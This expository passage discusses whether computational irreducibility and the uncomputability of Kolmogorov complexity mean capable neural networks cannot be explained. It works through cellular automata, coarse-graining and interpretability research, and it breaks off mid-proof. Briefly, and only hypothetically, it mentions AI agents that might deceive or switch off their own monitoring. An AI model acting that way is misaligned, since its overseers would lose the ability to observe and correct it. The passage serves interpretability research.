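# Computational irreducibility as a limit on explaining capable neural networks

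## The argument and the terms it uses

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less work than running it step by step. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer who named the property, found his best-known examples in tiny programs. He now thinks that neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, get their abilities from computational irreducibility. If so, running a capable network may be the only way to know what it will do, which would be a problem for researchers who study the insides of networks in the hope of spotting dangerous aims early. A second limit, from mathematics, is that no program can compute the length of the shortest description of every object it is given. Either limit can seem to imply that nobody will ever explain a capable network. Simplicity bias, the tendency of network architectures and training to produce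 functions with short descriptions, is a reason to doubt that conclusion.

### Weights, traces and explanations

A neural network is a long piece of arithmetic that turns one list of numbers into another. In the standard design, which Wolfram lays out in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), the numbers flow through a series of layers, and each layer consists of simple units, or neurons. A neuron multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias) and passes on the total, except that a negative total becomes zero. For a neuron with two inputs:

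y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

A neuron with weights of 0.5 and −3 and a bias of 1 computes 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 for the inputs 2 and 1, so it outputs 0. For the inputs 2 and 0.2, it computes 1 − 0.6 + 1 = 1.4 and outputs 1.4. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, which repeats this step for every neuron in every layer. Large modern networks also contain other kinds of layers, but these too use only multiplication, addition and a few fixed functions. In a language model, the input is text split into words and pieces of words, called tokens, and the output is a probability for every possible next token. A small program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

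A network's weights are set by training, not written by a person. Training starts from random values and adjusts them a very large number of times to reduce the network's error on examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that people grow networks rather than build them. The result is a file of numbers. Wolfram's first example, a network that learns a function of a single number, has about 100 weights. Kimi K3, a language model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, and anyone has been able to download them all since July 2026, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The model uses only about 104 billion of them at a time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

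Mathematics and code specify such a network completely, yet its makers do not know how it does what it does. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prediction is limited less by any gap between theory and reality than by how intelligible the system is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find this odd by the standards of other sciences. A biologist would greatly value exact readings of every part of an organism and the freedom to change any part and rerun the experiment. Researchers already have this access to neural networks but still do not understand how they work.

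The trace of a run is the full record of every intermediate value in it. Anyone with the weights can produce a trace, but it is rarely informative. An explanation of a network is a description, shorter or easier to use than the trace, from which people can derive stated facts about the network's behaviour. Suppose a network takes a whole number in decimal digits and outputs whether it is even. The trace for 7,314 is a long column of decimals. "The output depends only on the last digit, and is 'even' for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8" is an explanation, and it gives the answer even for numbers the network has never been run on. An explanation is exact if it matches the network on every input, and approximate if it may err by a stated amount on a stated set of inputs, such as on one in a thousand of the numbers below a million.

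An explanation can be short without helping anyone understand a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is smaller than the original but does not, in general, make it easier to understand. They also hold that one can only interpret a network to a chosen level and measure of precision, so a person who wants rough guidance and a person who wants a guarantee are looking for different explanations of the same weights.

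A recent proof in mathematics is a very large example of a complete record without an explanation. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and it has passed several independent checks. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it unreadable. Although the proof contains every step, mathematicians still do not know why the hypothesis is true.

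Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared it to turning a program's machine code back into source code that a programmer can read, in a passage quoted by the blogger testingthewaters in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026). The field has recently adopted more modest goals. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand network mechanisms fully, but in December 2026 Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

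### The argument in premises

Much of the worry about networks concerns what they might try to do, and describing that requires two more terms. A policy is the mapping from situations to actions that an agent follows. For a robot in a maze, one could write the policy as a table that lists which way to go at each junction. Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that one predicts better by assuming the system pursues some outcome than by listing its responses. If somebody moves a wall in the maze, assuming that the robot is heading for the exit predicts its moves better than the table does. A language model becomes an agent when the software around it turns its outputs into actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and feeds the results back in as new input. The weights and that software together determine a policy, although nobody has written it out as a table or could do so.

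The argument then runs like this:

1. Some computations have no shortcut, meaning that no method gives their outcome with substantially less work than running them.
2. Capable neural networks perform computations of this kind.
3. The networks' pursuit of goals is among those computations.
4. So no explanation of a capable network, and in particular of its goals, can replace running it.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if we also assume that an explanation worth having would let someone learn the outcome without running the computation, and so would be a shortcut. People seldom state this assumption.

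Wolfram argues that training picks out complicated processes that happen to give the right results, so people can trace every step but should not expect what he calls a "global human-level explanation". In *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), Peter Park extends the point to agents, arguing that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is to run it in the exact environment it will face. Several readers, including Erik, Beren and Beth, objected that people may be able to learn broad facts about a system, such as whether it is deceptive or what it intends, even when they cannot learn its detailed behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and conjecture, without proof, that people can understand everything important in the behaviour of such systems, a view they call Explanatory Optimism.

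### Description length and running time

The argument is about running time, but the word "explanation" suggests description length, and the two are easily confused. Description length is the number of bits needed to write down an object in a fixed language. When that language is the one used by a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program), the length of the shortest description is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. Running time is the number of steps a program takes to finish, and an object's logical depth is the running time of its shortest, or nearly shortest, programs. An object's Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth can each be high or low regardless of the other.

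| Object | Shortest description | Time to produce it from that description |
|---|---|---|
| "01" written half a million times | Short: one line of code | Fast: about a million steps |
| The first million cells of the centre column of Rule 30 | Short: a rule with eight entries, a starting row and a count | Apparently slow: on the order of a trillion cell updates |
| A million coin flips | Long: about a million bits, in effect the string itself | Fast: copy it out |
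| A random row of a million cells, together with the row that Rule 30 makes of it 1,000 steps later | Long: about a million bits for the first row, plus the rule | Apparently slow: about a billion cell updates |

Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. When the row starts with a single black cell, the column below that cell looks like a run of coin flips. Wolfram Research's *A Million Bits of the Center Column* (2017) contains the first million cells of that column. Computing the nth cell directly takes on the order of n² cell updates. The table includes the word "apparently" because nobody has proved that there is no much faster method. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram asked whether computing the nth cell requires effort at least proportional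 to n, and *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) still treats that as an open problem.

The object in the last row of the table includes both the random starting row and the later row computed from it, because the later row alone is probably as quick to print as any other million coin flips, without running Rule 30. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that, from a random starting row, every cell at every later step is still as likely to be black as white. (The colour of a later cell flips whenever the leftmost starting cell that can affect it flips, and that starting cell is equally likely to be either colour.) Listing both rows takes about two million bits and is fast, while listing only the starting row and running the rule takes half as many bits but a billion updates. People often choose a longer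 description that is quicker to use when they explain things. A table of logarithms, for example, is longer than the formula behind it, but for centuries it was more useful.

A trained network always has a finite description, consisting of its weights file and a short program that runs them. We can ask whether a much shorter description exists, which is a question about length, or whether any description gives the network's outputs with much less computation than a forward pass, which is a question about time. Answering one does not answer the other.

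Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, reasons that a full explanation of a language model would be a set of human-readable rules covering all inputs. Such a set would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built from hand-written if-then rules. Since expert systems turned out to be far weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities must lie in whatever the rules cannot capture. Cheng relates this argument to Wolfram's and to a theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. Cheng distinguishes the three by their methods of proof and the strength of their conclusions, but they also differ in subject. Cheng's argument concerns what people can write down, Wolfram's concerns running time, and the theorem concerns the length of an explanation.

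### One pass, all inputs, or an agent at work

"Running the network" in the conclusion can mean running it once, running it on every input, or letting it act in an environment. The conditions for irreducibility differ considerably among these.

A single forward pass, with the weights and input fixed, is irreducible if no calculation gives the same output with less work. *AI and World Models* (2026) makes a similar claim, that the only way to predict a network's behaviour on certain inputs is to simulate the network on precisely those inputs. A forward pass takes a known amount of arithmetic, roughly a hundred billion multiplications per token for a network with as many active weights as Kimi K3. With Rule 30, one can ask how the work grows as n grows without limit, but a single pass has no n, so "substantially less work" has to mean a saving by some large factor.

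The network's behaviour over all inputs is a much bigger object. A safety researcher may want to know whether any prompt makes a model give instructions for a weapon. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ different prompts just ten tokens long, and each forward pass covers only one. That is too many to run, so the researcher can either test a sample and accept the risk, or reason from the weights to a statement about every input, which is an explanation in the sense above. The contrast between explaining and running is therefore different here, because running the network can't give the whole answer.

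Another case is an agent that acts in an environment over many steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the model, which only assigns probabilities to the next token, from the system, which also includes the sampling, the tools and everything else around the model. Only systems act in the world. Each action changes the situation the agent meets next, so the outcome depends on facts that are not in the weights. Park has this case in mind, and in his replies to critics he stresses that ignorance of the environment limits prediction even for someone who knows the agent's internals completely.

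*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) gives a formal version. It models an agent and an environment, each with a state. The question is whether the pair, from a given start, will ever reach a state with some property, such as one where the agent has switched off its own monitoring. The paper derives that, for any agent that meets its definition of autonomy, at least one such question is undecidable, meaning that no program answers it correctly for every start. This is a stronger claim than irreducibility, which only rules out answering faster than the process itself. Running the pair will reveal a "yes" if the state turns up, but if it never does, the run continues and the observer never learns that the answer is "no".

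## Computations that have no known shortcut

The argument's first premise is that some computations have no shortcut. Most of the evidence for it comes from cellular automata like Rule 30, which are simple enough to run by hand. Three cells, each black (1) or white (0), determine a cell's next colour. They have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns an outcome to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 of these elementary rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255 by reading the eight outcomes as a binary number.

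### Rule 30 and Rule 90

Rule 30 is

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

where OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. Start with a single black cell. For the white cell just to its left, the three colours are 0, 0, 1, and the rule gives 0 XOR (0 OR 1) = 1. For the black cell itself they are 0, 1, 0, which gives 0 XOR 1 = 1, and for the cell to its right they are 1, 0, 0, which gives 1 XOR 0 = 1. So the next row is 1 1 1. In the row after that, the centre cell has three black cells above it and becomes 1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 0. Five steps give:

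```
row 0            1
row 1          1 1 1
row 2        1 1 0 0 1
row 3      1 1 0 1 1 1 1
row 4    1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
row 5  1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
```

The centre column reads 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 so far. Nobody has found a formula for how it continues.

Rule 90 leaves out the centre cell: new cell = left XOR right. From the same start it gives:

```
row 0            1
row 1          1 0 1
row 2        1 0 0 0 1
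row 3      1 0 1 0 1 0 1
row 4    1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
row 5  1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1
```

In Rule 90, a new cell is black (1) if the sum of the two cells diagonally above it is odd, and white (0) if the sum is even. Pascal's triangle grows by the same addition. When Rule 90 starts from a single black cell, every second cell of a row, counting from the left edge, is therefore a binomial coefficient modulo 2, and the cells in between are white. For example, row 4 of Pascal's triangle is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, so row 4 of Rule 90 is black only at its two ends.

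This gives a way to skip the rows in between. The numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle are the coefficients of (1 + x)ⁿ. Modulo 2, (1 + x)² = 1 + 2x + x² reduces to 1 + x². Squaring again gives (1 + x)⁴ = 1 + x⁴, and in general (1 + x)ᵐ = 1 + xᵐ whenever m is a power of two. One million is 524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64, so modulo 2 the millionth row is the product of seven factors, from (1 + x⁵²⁴²⁸⁸) down to (1 + x⁶⁴). In that product, xᵏ appears exactly when k is a sum of some of those seven numbers. Entry 576 is 512 + 64, so it is black. Entry 600 would also need 16 and 8, which are not among the seven, so it is white. The colour of any cell in the millionth row can be found by comparing the binary digits of two numbers, each at most twenty digits long, whereas running the rule that far takes about a trillion cell updates.

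The two rules look almost equally simple and differ by one term. Wolfram writes Rule 30 as p + q + r + qr modulo 2, where p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells. Without the product qr, this is Rule 150, for which mathematicians have a complete algebraic theory. When a rule only adds, the pattern grown from several black cells is the sum of the patterns each would grow alone, and shortcuts like the one above follow from that. In Rule 150, for instance, the column next to the centre is black exactly when the binary form of the row number ends in an odd number of zeros (counting the starting row as row 1). The product in Rule 30 makes the effect of one cell depend on its neighbour, so its patterns can't be added in this way.

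### From a conjecture to a definition

After studying these rules in the early 1980s, Wolfram suggested in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), which treats physical processes as computations, that many systems cannot be predicted with much less computation than they perform themselves. Physicists had usually assumed that a good enough model would provide such a shortcut. One exists for two bodies orbiting each other, but nobody has found one for three bodies in general. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram explained the lack of shortcuts with the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform computations of equal sophistication. A person or machine trying to predict such a process is also performing a computation, one no more sophisticated than the process itself, so in general it cannot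 reach the result sooner.

This is a conjecture supported by computer experiments, and for a long time its central term, computational irreducibility, had no exact definition. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) argues that it is too strict to require that nobody can find row n without first going through all the earlier rows. A program could work through slightly altered versions of all the rows and repair the last one at the end. It would never produce the true earlier rows, yet nobody would call it a shortcut. According to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), the difficulty lies in the phrase "not too different", because the definition has to allow other routes that stay close to the original one and specify how close they must be.

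Zwirn and Delahaye considered several repairs before settling on one. The first was to require every row to have great logical depth, but this fails for a process that outputs a single yes or no at each step, because printing one bit is always quick. Another was to require only that no program find row n faster than the automaton does. They rejected this as incomplete because it leaves out the intuition that any program must follow roughly the same path as the automaton.

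Their final definition compares every possible program with the fastest one that writes out all the rows in order. Let T(n) be the time this program takes to reach row n, so T(n)/n is its average time per row. A rule is computationally irreducible if it meets two conditions. Every program that can find row n for any given n must produce along the way a series of intermediate results, one for each earlier row. A single fixed program must also be able to turn the ith result into row i in a time that becomes negligible compared with T(i)/i as i grows.

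They use this to prove that an irreducible rule has no shortcut. Any program that computes the rows of such a rule can be modified to pause each time it produces an intermediate result, convert that result into the true row, write the row down and continue. The pauses add negligible time. The modified program writes out every row in order, so it cannot be faster than the fastest program that does this. The original program therefore cannot be faster either, except by a constant factor.

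Zwirn and Delahaye list candidates for the definition, including Rule 30, Rule 110, the nth prime number and 2ⁿ written in decimal, but they leave proving that any of these meets it as an open problem. The last candidate looks wrong, because repeated squaring reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ in about twenty rounds and skips almost all the smaller powers. (Wolfram makes the same point about powers of 3.) With fast methods for multiplying long numbers, the time grows only a little faster than n, while writing out every power on the way takes on the order of n² steps. People naturally define 2ⁿ as a chain of doublings, but computing it doesn't require following the whole chain, and the same could conceivably be true of the steps in Rule 30.

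The definition also applies only to processes that never end. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest program for a single finite result is always one that stores the answer and prints it. The number of steps depends on the type of computer too. A Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) needs about n² steps to check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards if it has one tape, and about n steps if it has two.

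### What mathematicians have proved

Some limits on prediction have been proved. The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, we could write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses the predictor to check whether that program stops when given its own text. The second program would then run forever if the answer is yes and stop if the answer is no. Given its own text, it would stop if and only if it does not stop, so the predictor cannot exist.

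The proof of the time hierarchy theorem uses a similar argument with a time limit, and the theorem is closer to irreducibility because it concerns how long a computation takes. In Zwirn and Delahaye's example, a computer can solve some problems in about n²(log n)² steps but not in about n². The proof constructs such a problem. To find the answer for a given input, one takes the program that the input encodes, runs it for a limited time, and reverses its output. No fast program can solve this problem, because when given its own code it would have to output the opposite of what it does output.

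Zwirn and Delahaye derive from this that no method can speed up a universal machine, which can run any program, by more than roughly a factor of (log n)². This proves a version of the claim that there is no general shortcut for running programs, and it may be the strongest support for the first premise. Particular programs can still have shortcuts. Rule 90, which a universal machine can run, has a very good one.

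Rule 110 connects these theorems to cellular automata. Under this rule a new cell is black if the centre or right cell is black, unless all three are. Its patterns contain small shapes that travel across a regular background and change when they collide. In a proof published in 2004, Matthew Cook showed how to arrange these shapes in the starting row so that their collisions carry out any computation. Rule 110 is therefore universal, and because the halting problem is undecidable, no program can determine for every starting row and pattern whether the row will ever lead to the pattern.

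Cook's construction was extremely slow, because the number of Rule 110 steps grew exponentially with the length of the computation it imitated. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods reduced the number of steps to a polynomial, meaning some fixed power of that length. Their result implies that predicting Rule 110 for a given number of steps is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P translates into it easily, so a fast parallel method for solving it would give one for every problem in P.

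A "fast parallel method" here means one that puts a problem in the class NC, which contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time polynomial in log n. Most researchers conjecture that P-complete problems lie outside NC. If so, even an enormous number of processors could not reduce a million steps of Rule 110 to a few hundred rounds for every starting row. Researchers do sometimes find fast parallel methods for problems that long lacked them. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Chatterjee and four co-authors showed that such a method exists for pairing off two groups of people according to who is willing to date whom, which had been an open question since the 1980s. That problem was not known to be P-complete, however, whereas a similar discovery about Rule 110 would put all of P in NC.

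P-completeness is limited evidence against shortcuts because it concerns the number of parallel rounds and leaves the total amount of work open. The standard P-complete problem is evaluating a circuit of logic gates, which a single computer can do in time proportional to the circuit's size. P-completeness therefore doesn't rule out a method that finds row n of Rule 110 with far fewer than n² updates. Universality and P-completeness are also claims about the hardest starting rows. Wolfram says that universality does not establish how long a result takes from one particular start, such as a single black cell.

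### The Rule 30 prizes

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column of the pattern that Rule 30 produces from a single black cell.

The first question is whether the centre column of Rule 30 ever becomes periodic, repeating the same block for ever from some point on. It does not in the first billion steps, but a long irregular stretch can come before a repeating one. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for 251 steps and then apparently stays one colour for good. In 1986 Erica Jen proved that no two columns of Rule 30 can both be periodic. Since new = left XOR (centre OR right), it follows that left = new XOR (centre OR right), so two neighbouring columns determine everything to their left. If both repeated, the whole left side would repeat too, which is incompatible with the starting row. One column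 alone does not determine its neighbours, so the proof does not rule out a single periodic column.

*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves the simplest case, that no column ever settles on a single colour, whichever finite set of black cells one starts with. For the centre cell to stay white for ever, the left half of the starting row would need black cells at every odd distance from the centre beyond some point, which would take infinitely many. The next case, whether a column can end up alternating between the two colours, is open.

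The second question is whether black and white cells occur equally often in the long run. Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black cells in the first billion, which is 25,038 more than half. A billion tosses of a fair coin would typically miss half by around 16,000, so the count is consistent with a fair coin. The count is not a proof, though, and the equal-chances result for random starting rows does not carry over, because the column below a single black cell is one fixed sequence.

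The third question, whether finding the nth cell of the centre column takes at least on the order of n steps, comes closest to irreducibility. Wolfram knew of no method whose number of steps grows as a smaller power of n than the n² updates needed to run the rule. If the answer is yes, the column never becomes periodic, because finding a cell of a repeating column only requires working out the remainder of n after division by the period.

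The informal wording of the third question differs slightly from Wolfram's formal statement. Under the informal wording, a program that takes about 3n steps is not a shortcut, because it still takes on the order of n steps. The formal statement conjectures that no program keeps its number of steps below a fixed multiple of n, and this program would refute it. Neither version addresses whether the computation really requires on the order of n² steps. A method that took n log n steps would be consistent with both versions, yet it would compute the column in far fewer steps than running the rule. Wolfram calls the choice of n somewhat arbitrary.

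Evidence for a "yes" consists mainly of failed attempts to find a shortcut. Wolfram ran many statistical tests on the column and found no significant departure from randomness, and he tried without success to train neural networks to compute it. A proof also rules out small finite automata, which are very fast machines with a fixed number of internal states that read their input one symbol at a time. A tiny one can generate the Rule 150 column described above from the binary digits of n, but *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that any finite automaton that does this for Rule 30, reading the lowest digit first, needs at least 8,191 states.

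All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an amateur research site devoted to them. They remained open even though AI systems settled several famous problems about the limits of computation that year. Answering "yes" to the third question would require a lower bound, a proof that every method needs at least a certain amount of computation. Wolfram wrote in 2019 that almost all known lower bounds were weak and amounted to little more than the time needed to read the input. Stronger ones have since been proved. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. A day later, OpenAI proved that the amount of computation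 needed to multiply two n-by-n tables grows as n to the power 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had expected any lower bound above n² to be almost as hard to find as a solution to P versus NP.

P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It is still open, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. These cases give mixed evidence about Rule 30. Lower bounds can clearly now be proved, but the new ones concern arithmetic on tables of numbers, which has a great deal of algebraic structure. The product in Rule 30 destroys the kind of structure that makes Rules 90 and 150 tractable.

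### Coarse-graining

The main reply to Wolfram is that many systems may be irreducible in detail, but this does not make them unpredictable in the ways that matter. Physicists, for example, predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether cellular automata can be predicted in a similar way. They reported their first results in a 2004 letter, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, and the full study in 2006 in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*.

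Coarse-graining replaces a system's detailed state with a summary that follows a rule of its own. The difficulty is to find a summary for which such a rule exists. Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for one as follows:

1. Choose a block length N and treat each block of N cells as one large cell with 2ᴺ possible values.
2. Run the original rule for N steps on every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, and record what the middle block becomes.
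3. Choose a projection, which gives each block value a symbol from a shorter list, so that some different blocks share a symbol.
4. Check every case from step 2. If two sets of blocks have the same three symbols, their middle blocks must also end up with the same symbol. If this always holds, the symbols follow a rule of their own. If it ever fails, try another projection or another N.

Running the original rule and then summarising the result had to give exactly the same picture as summarising the starting row and then running the new rule. The search grows quickly with block size N, because there are 14 ways to project blocks onto two colours for N = 2 and 65,534 for N = 4.

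Rule 146 is a good example because its pattern looks random and one can check the result by hand. A new cell is black when the three cells above it are 001, 100 or 111, and white otherwise. With N = 3, a block counts as black only if all three of its cells are black. Three neighbouring cells in the next row depend on five cells above. For all three to be black, each run of three among those five must be 001, 100 or 111. If the first run is 001, the next begins with 01, which is not allowed. If it is 100, the next must be 001, and the one after that begins with 01. The first run must therefore be 111, which forces all five cells to be black. By the same argument, a black block needs seven black cells two steps back and nine three steps back, which make three whole blocks. A block is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours were black before. So the blocks follow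 Rule 128, one of the simplest rules, under which black stretches shrink from both ends until they vanish.

Rule 128 makes an exact prediction about Rule 146, but not a very informative one. The projection gives the same symbol to seven of the eight possible blocks, and nearly everything that happens in Rule 146 happens among those seven. From a random starting row, a given block can be black after thirty steps only if 63 particular cells were all black at the start, a one in 2⁶³ chance. The summary soon turns white almost everywhere and stays that way, while the pattern underneath goes on looking random.

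Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of lost detail. Irrelevant detail stops affecting the original system after a few steps. Relevant detail keeps affecting it, but only in ways the summary ignores. In the step from Rule 146 to Rule 128, for example, changing a single starting cell can produce differences that spread without limit while the summary stays the same. The two also found summaries of Rule 146 that drop only irrelevant detail, but these save far less. Only two of the 64 block values are redundant with blocks of six cells, and 652 of 2,048 are redundant with blocks of eleven.

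Other summaries are more useful. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld gave each pair of cells one of three colours, for no cars, one car or two. The colours follow their own rule, and its pictures show empty road, flowing traffic and jams, but not individual cars.

Israeli and Goldenfeld managed to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including rules from all four of Wolfram's classes of behaviour, but a coarse-grained summary may be nearly empty. Rule 110 is the one elementary rule proven universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation. Its simple summary works because certain five-cell blocks can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. The summary colours these blocks black and all others white, so it is entirely white from the first step onwards. Israeli and Goldenfeld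 themselves call this prediction trivial. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) overstates the result when it presents Rule 110 as becoming a much simpler predictable system. A better example is a universal automaton with 14 colours that Albert and Culik designed. With one way of filling in the entries that its design leaves free, it has a four-colour summary in which nothing ever changes, and which correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure.

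The 16 rules that resisted were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants under swapping left with right or black with white. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had just run out of computing power, partly because their experiments suggested that almost every automaton has a summary at a large enough scale. But these 16 are the only elementary rules in which flipping one particular outer neighbour always flips the new cell and the formula also contains a product, like the qr in Rule 30. The first feature guarantees that every block has a possible predecessor. In Rule 30, the two cells at the right-hand end of the earlier row can have any values, and then each cell of the desired block, from right to left, fixes one more cell above. The trick that worked for Rule 110 needs impossible blocks, so it cannot work for these rules. Rules 90 and 150 share the first feature, but their formulas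 only add cells, and Israeli and Goldenfeld found that both rules can serve as summaries of themselves. This evidence does not prove that Rule 30 has no useful summary, but it suggests that faster computers alone may not find one.

### A matter of degree

Coarse-graining changes the question, but one can also object that irreducibility is not a yes-or-no property even when the question stays the same. Israeli and Goldenfeld call Wolfram's definition somewhat loose because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different machines. Wolfram allows that irreducible systems may have "superficial reducibility", which saves some of the work without changing how the work grows, though the distinction between superficial and real savings is not clear-cut.

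Rule 30 has savings of this kind. On the left of its pattern, the diagonals settle into repeating stripes, and the ragged edge of the striped region moves left by about a quarter of a cell per row. The centre cell of row n depends on a diamond of about n²/2 cells. Roughly 30 per cent of them lie in the striped region, where a program can copy the repeats instead of applying the rule, but the work still grows as n². In Rule 110, Israeli and Goldenfeld found that after the first 21 steps a table for blocks of 21 cells needs only about 3 per cent of its entries, because the other combinations no longer occur. Such savings may matter a good deal to someone with limited computing time, but they do not change the asymptotic growth rate.

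*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) reports a finding by Reisinger and colleagues that irreducibility seems to depend on how the problem is represented. Powers of two, for example, seem to need every step when described as repeated doubling, but not when described as repeated squaring.

Whether a shortcut exists depends most of all on the question. No shortcut is known for computing the centre column of Rule 30, but many other questions about the same pattern have one. Diagonals parallel to the right-hand edge all repeat, with periods that are powers of two. The 54th has a period of 4,194,304 rows, according to the site Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, so finding its cell in row one trillion requires computing only a strip 54 cells wide and about four million rows long. Condrey's theorem shows whether a column ever settles permanently on one colour, without running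 the rule. The proportion of black cells after a random start is also known in advance to be one half.

Which questions have shortcuts depends on the system. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the choice of a summary is only partly subjective, because the observer can choose only among summaries that follow a rule of their own, and the system determines which ones do. For example, we can use Rule 128 to find out whether a black triple will survive in Rule 146 without doing the rest of the computation, but it gives almost no help in finding the colour of one particular cell.

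## Kolmogorov complexity and why it cannot be computed

Kolmogorov complexity sets a limit based on the length of programs, while computational irreducibility concerns their running time. The mathematics of Kolmogorov complexity is much more settled, with short, undisputed proofs. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

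### The shortest program

Fix a universal computer U. It takes a program p, written as a string of bits, and outputs a string if the program ever stops. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest p for which U(p) = x.

Anything that fits in a file is a string, so a photograph, a proof and a network's weights each have a Kolmogorov complexity.

The value depends on U, because a language with a built-in command for π can print its digits with a shorter program than a language without one. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

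K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof is that an interpreter for V's language that runs on U, followed by V's shortest program for x, is a program for U that outputs x. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. If the interpreters in both directions are each a million bits long (125 kilobytes), the two complexities of a billion-bit weights file differ by at most 0.1% of the file's size.

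The theorem gives almost no information about short strings. For any particular string, one can design a universal computer on which a one-bit program prints it, so calling a particular 50-bit string complex in itself makes little sense. Similarly, whether an explanation of a network fits on one page depends heavily on which concepts the reader already has.

### Most strings have no short description

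There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and far fewer short programs. The number of programs shorter than n − c bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1.

There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ binary programs shorter than n − c bits, and each outputs at most one string. So fewer than one in 2ᶜ binary strings of length n has a program more than c bits shorter than itself.

For strings of a million bits and c = 20, fewer than one string in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) has a program shorter than 999,980 bits. Fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ can be shortened by more than ten per cent, or 100,000 bits. Compression software works because the files people want to keep are among the rare strings that can be compressed.

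By the same arithmetic, a weights file filled with coin flips would almost certainly have no description much shorter than itself. We can therefore expect a trained network to have a short description only if training is very unlike coin flipping, which is the claim behind simplicity bias.

### Why no program computes K

No program can compute K(x) for every x. One could try running every program in order of length and stopping at the first that prints x, but some programs run forever, and because the halting problem is undecidable, no general test separates these from programs that are merely slow. This does not by itself rule out other methods. The proof that none exists uses Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases like "the smallest whole number that takes more than fifteen words to describe". That phrase has twelve words, yet it seems to describe the number.

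1. Suppose there is a program C that takes any string x, always stops, and outputs K(x).
2. Write a program S that contains a number n. S goes through all strings in order of length, uses C to find the complexity of each, prints the first one whose complexity is greater than n, and stops.
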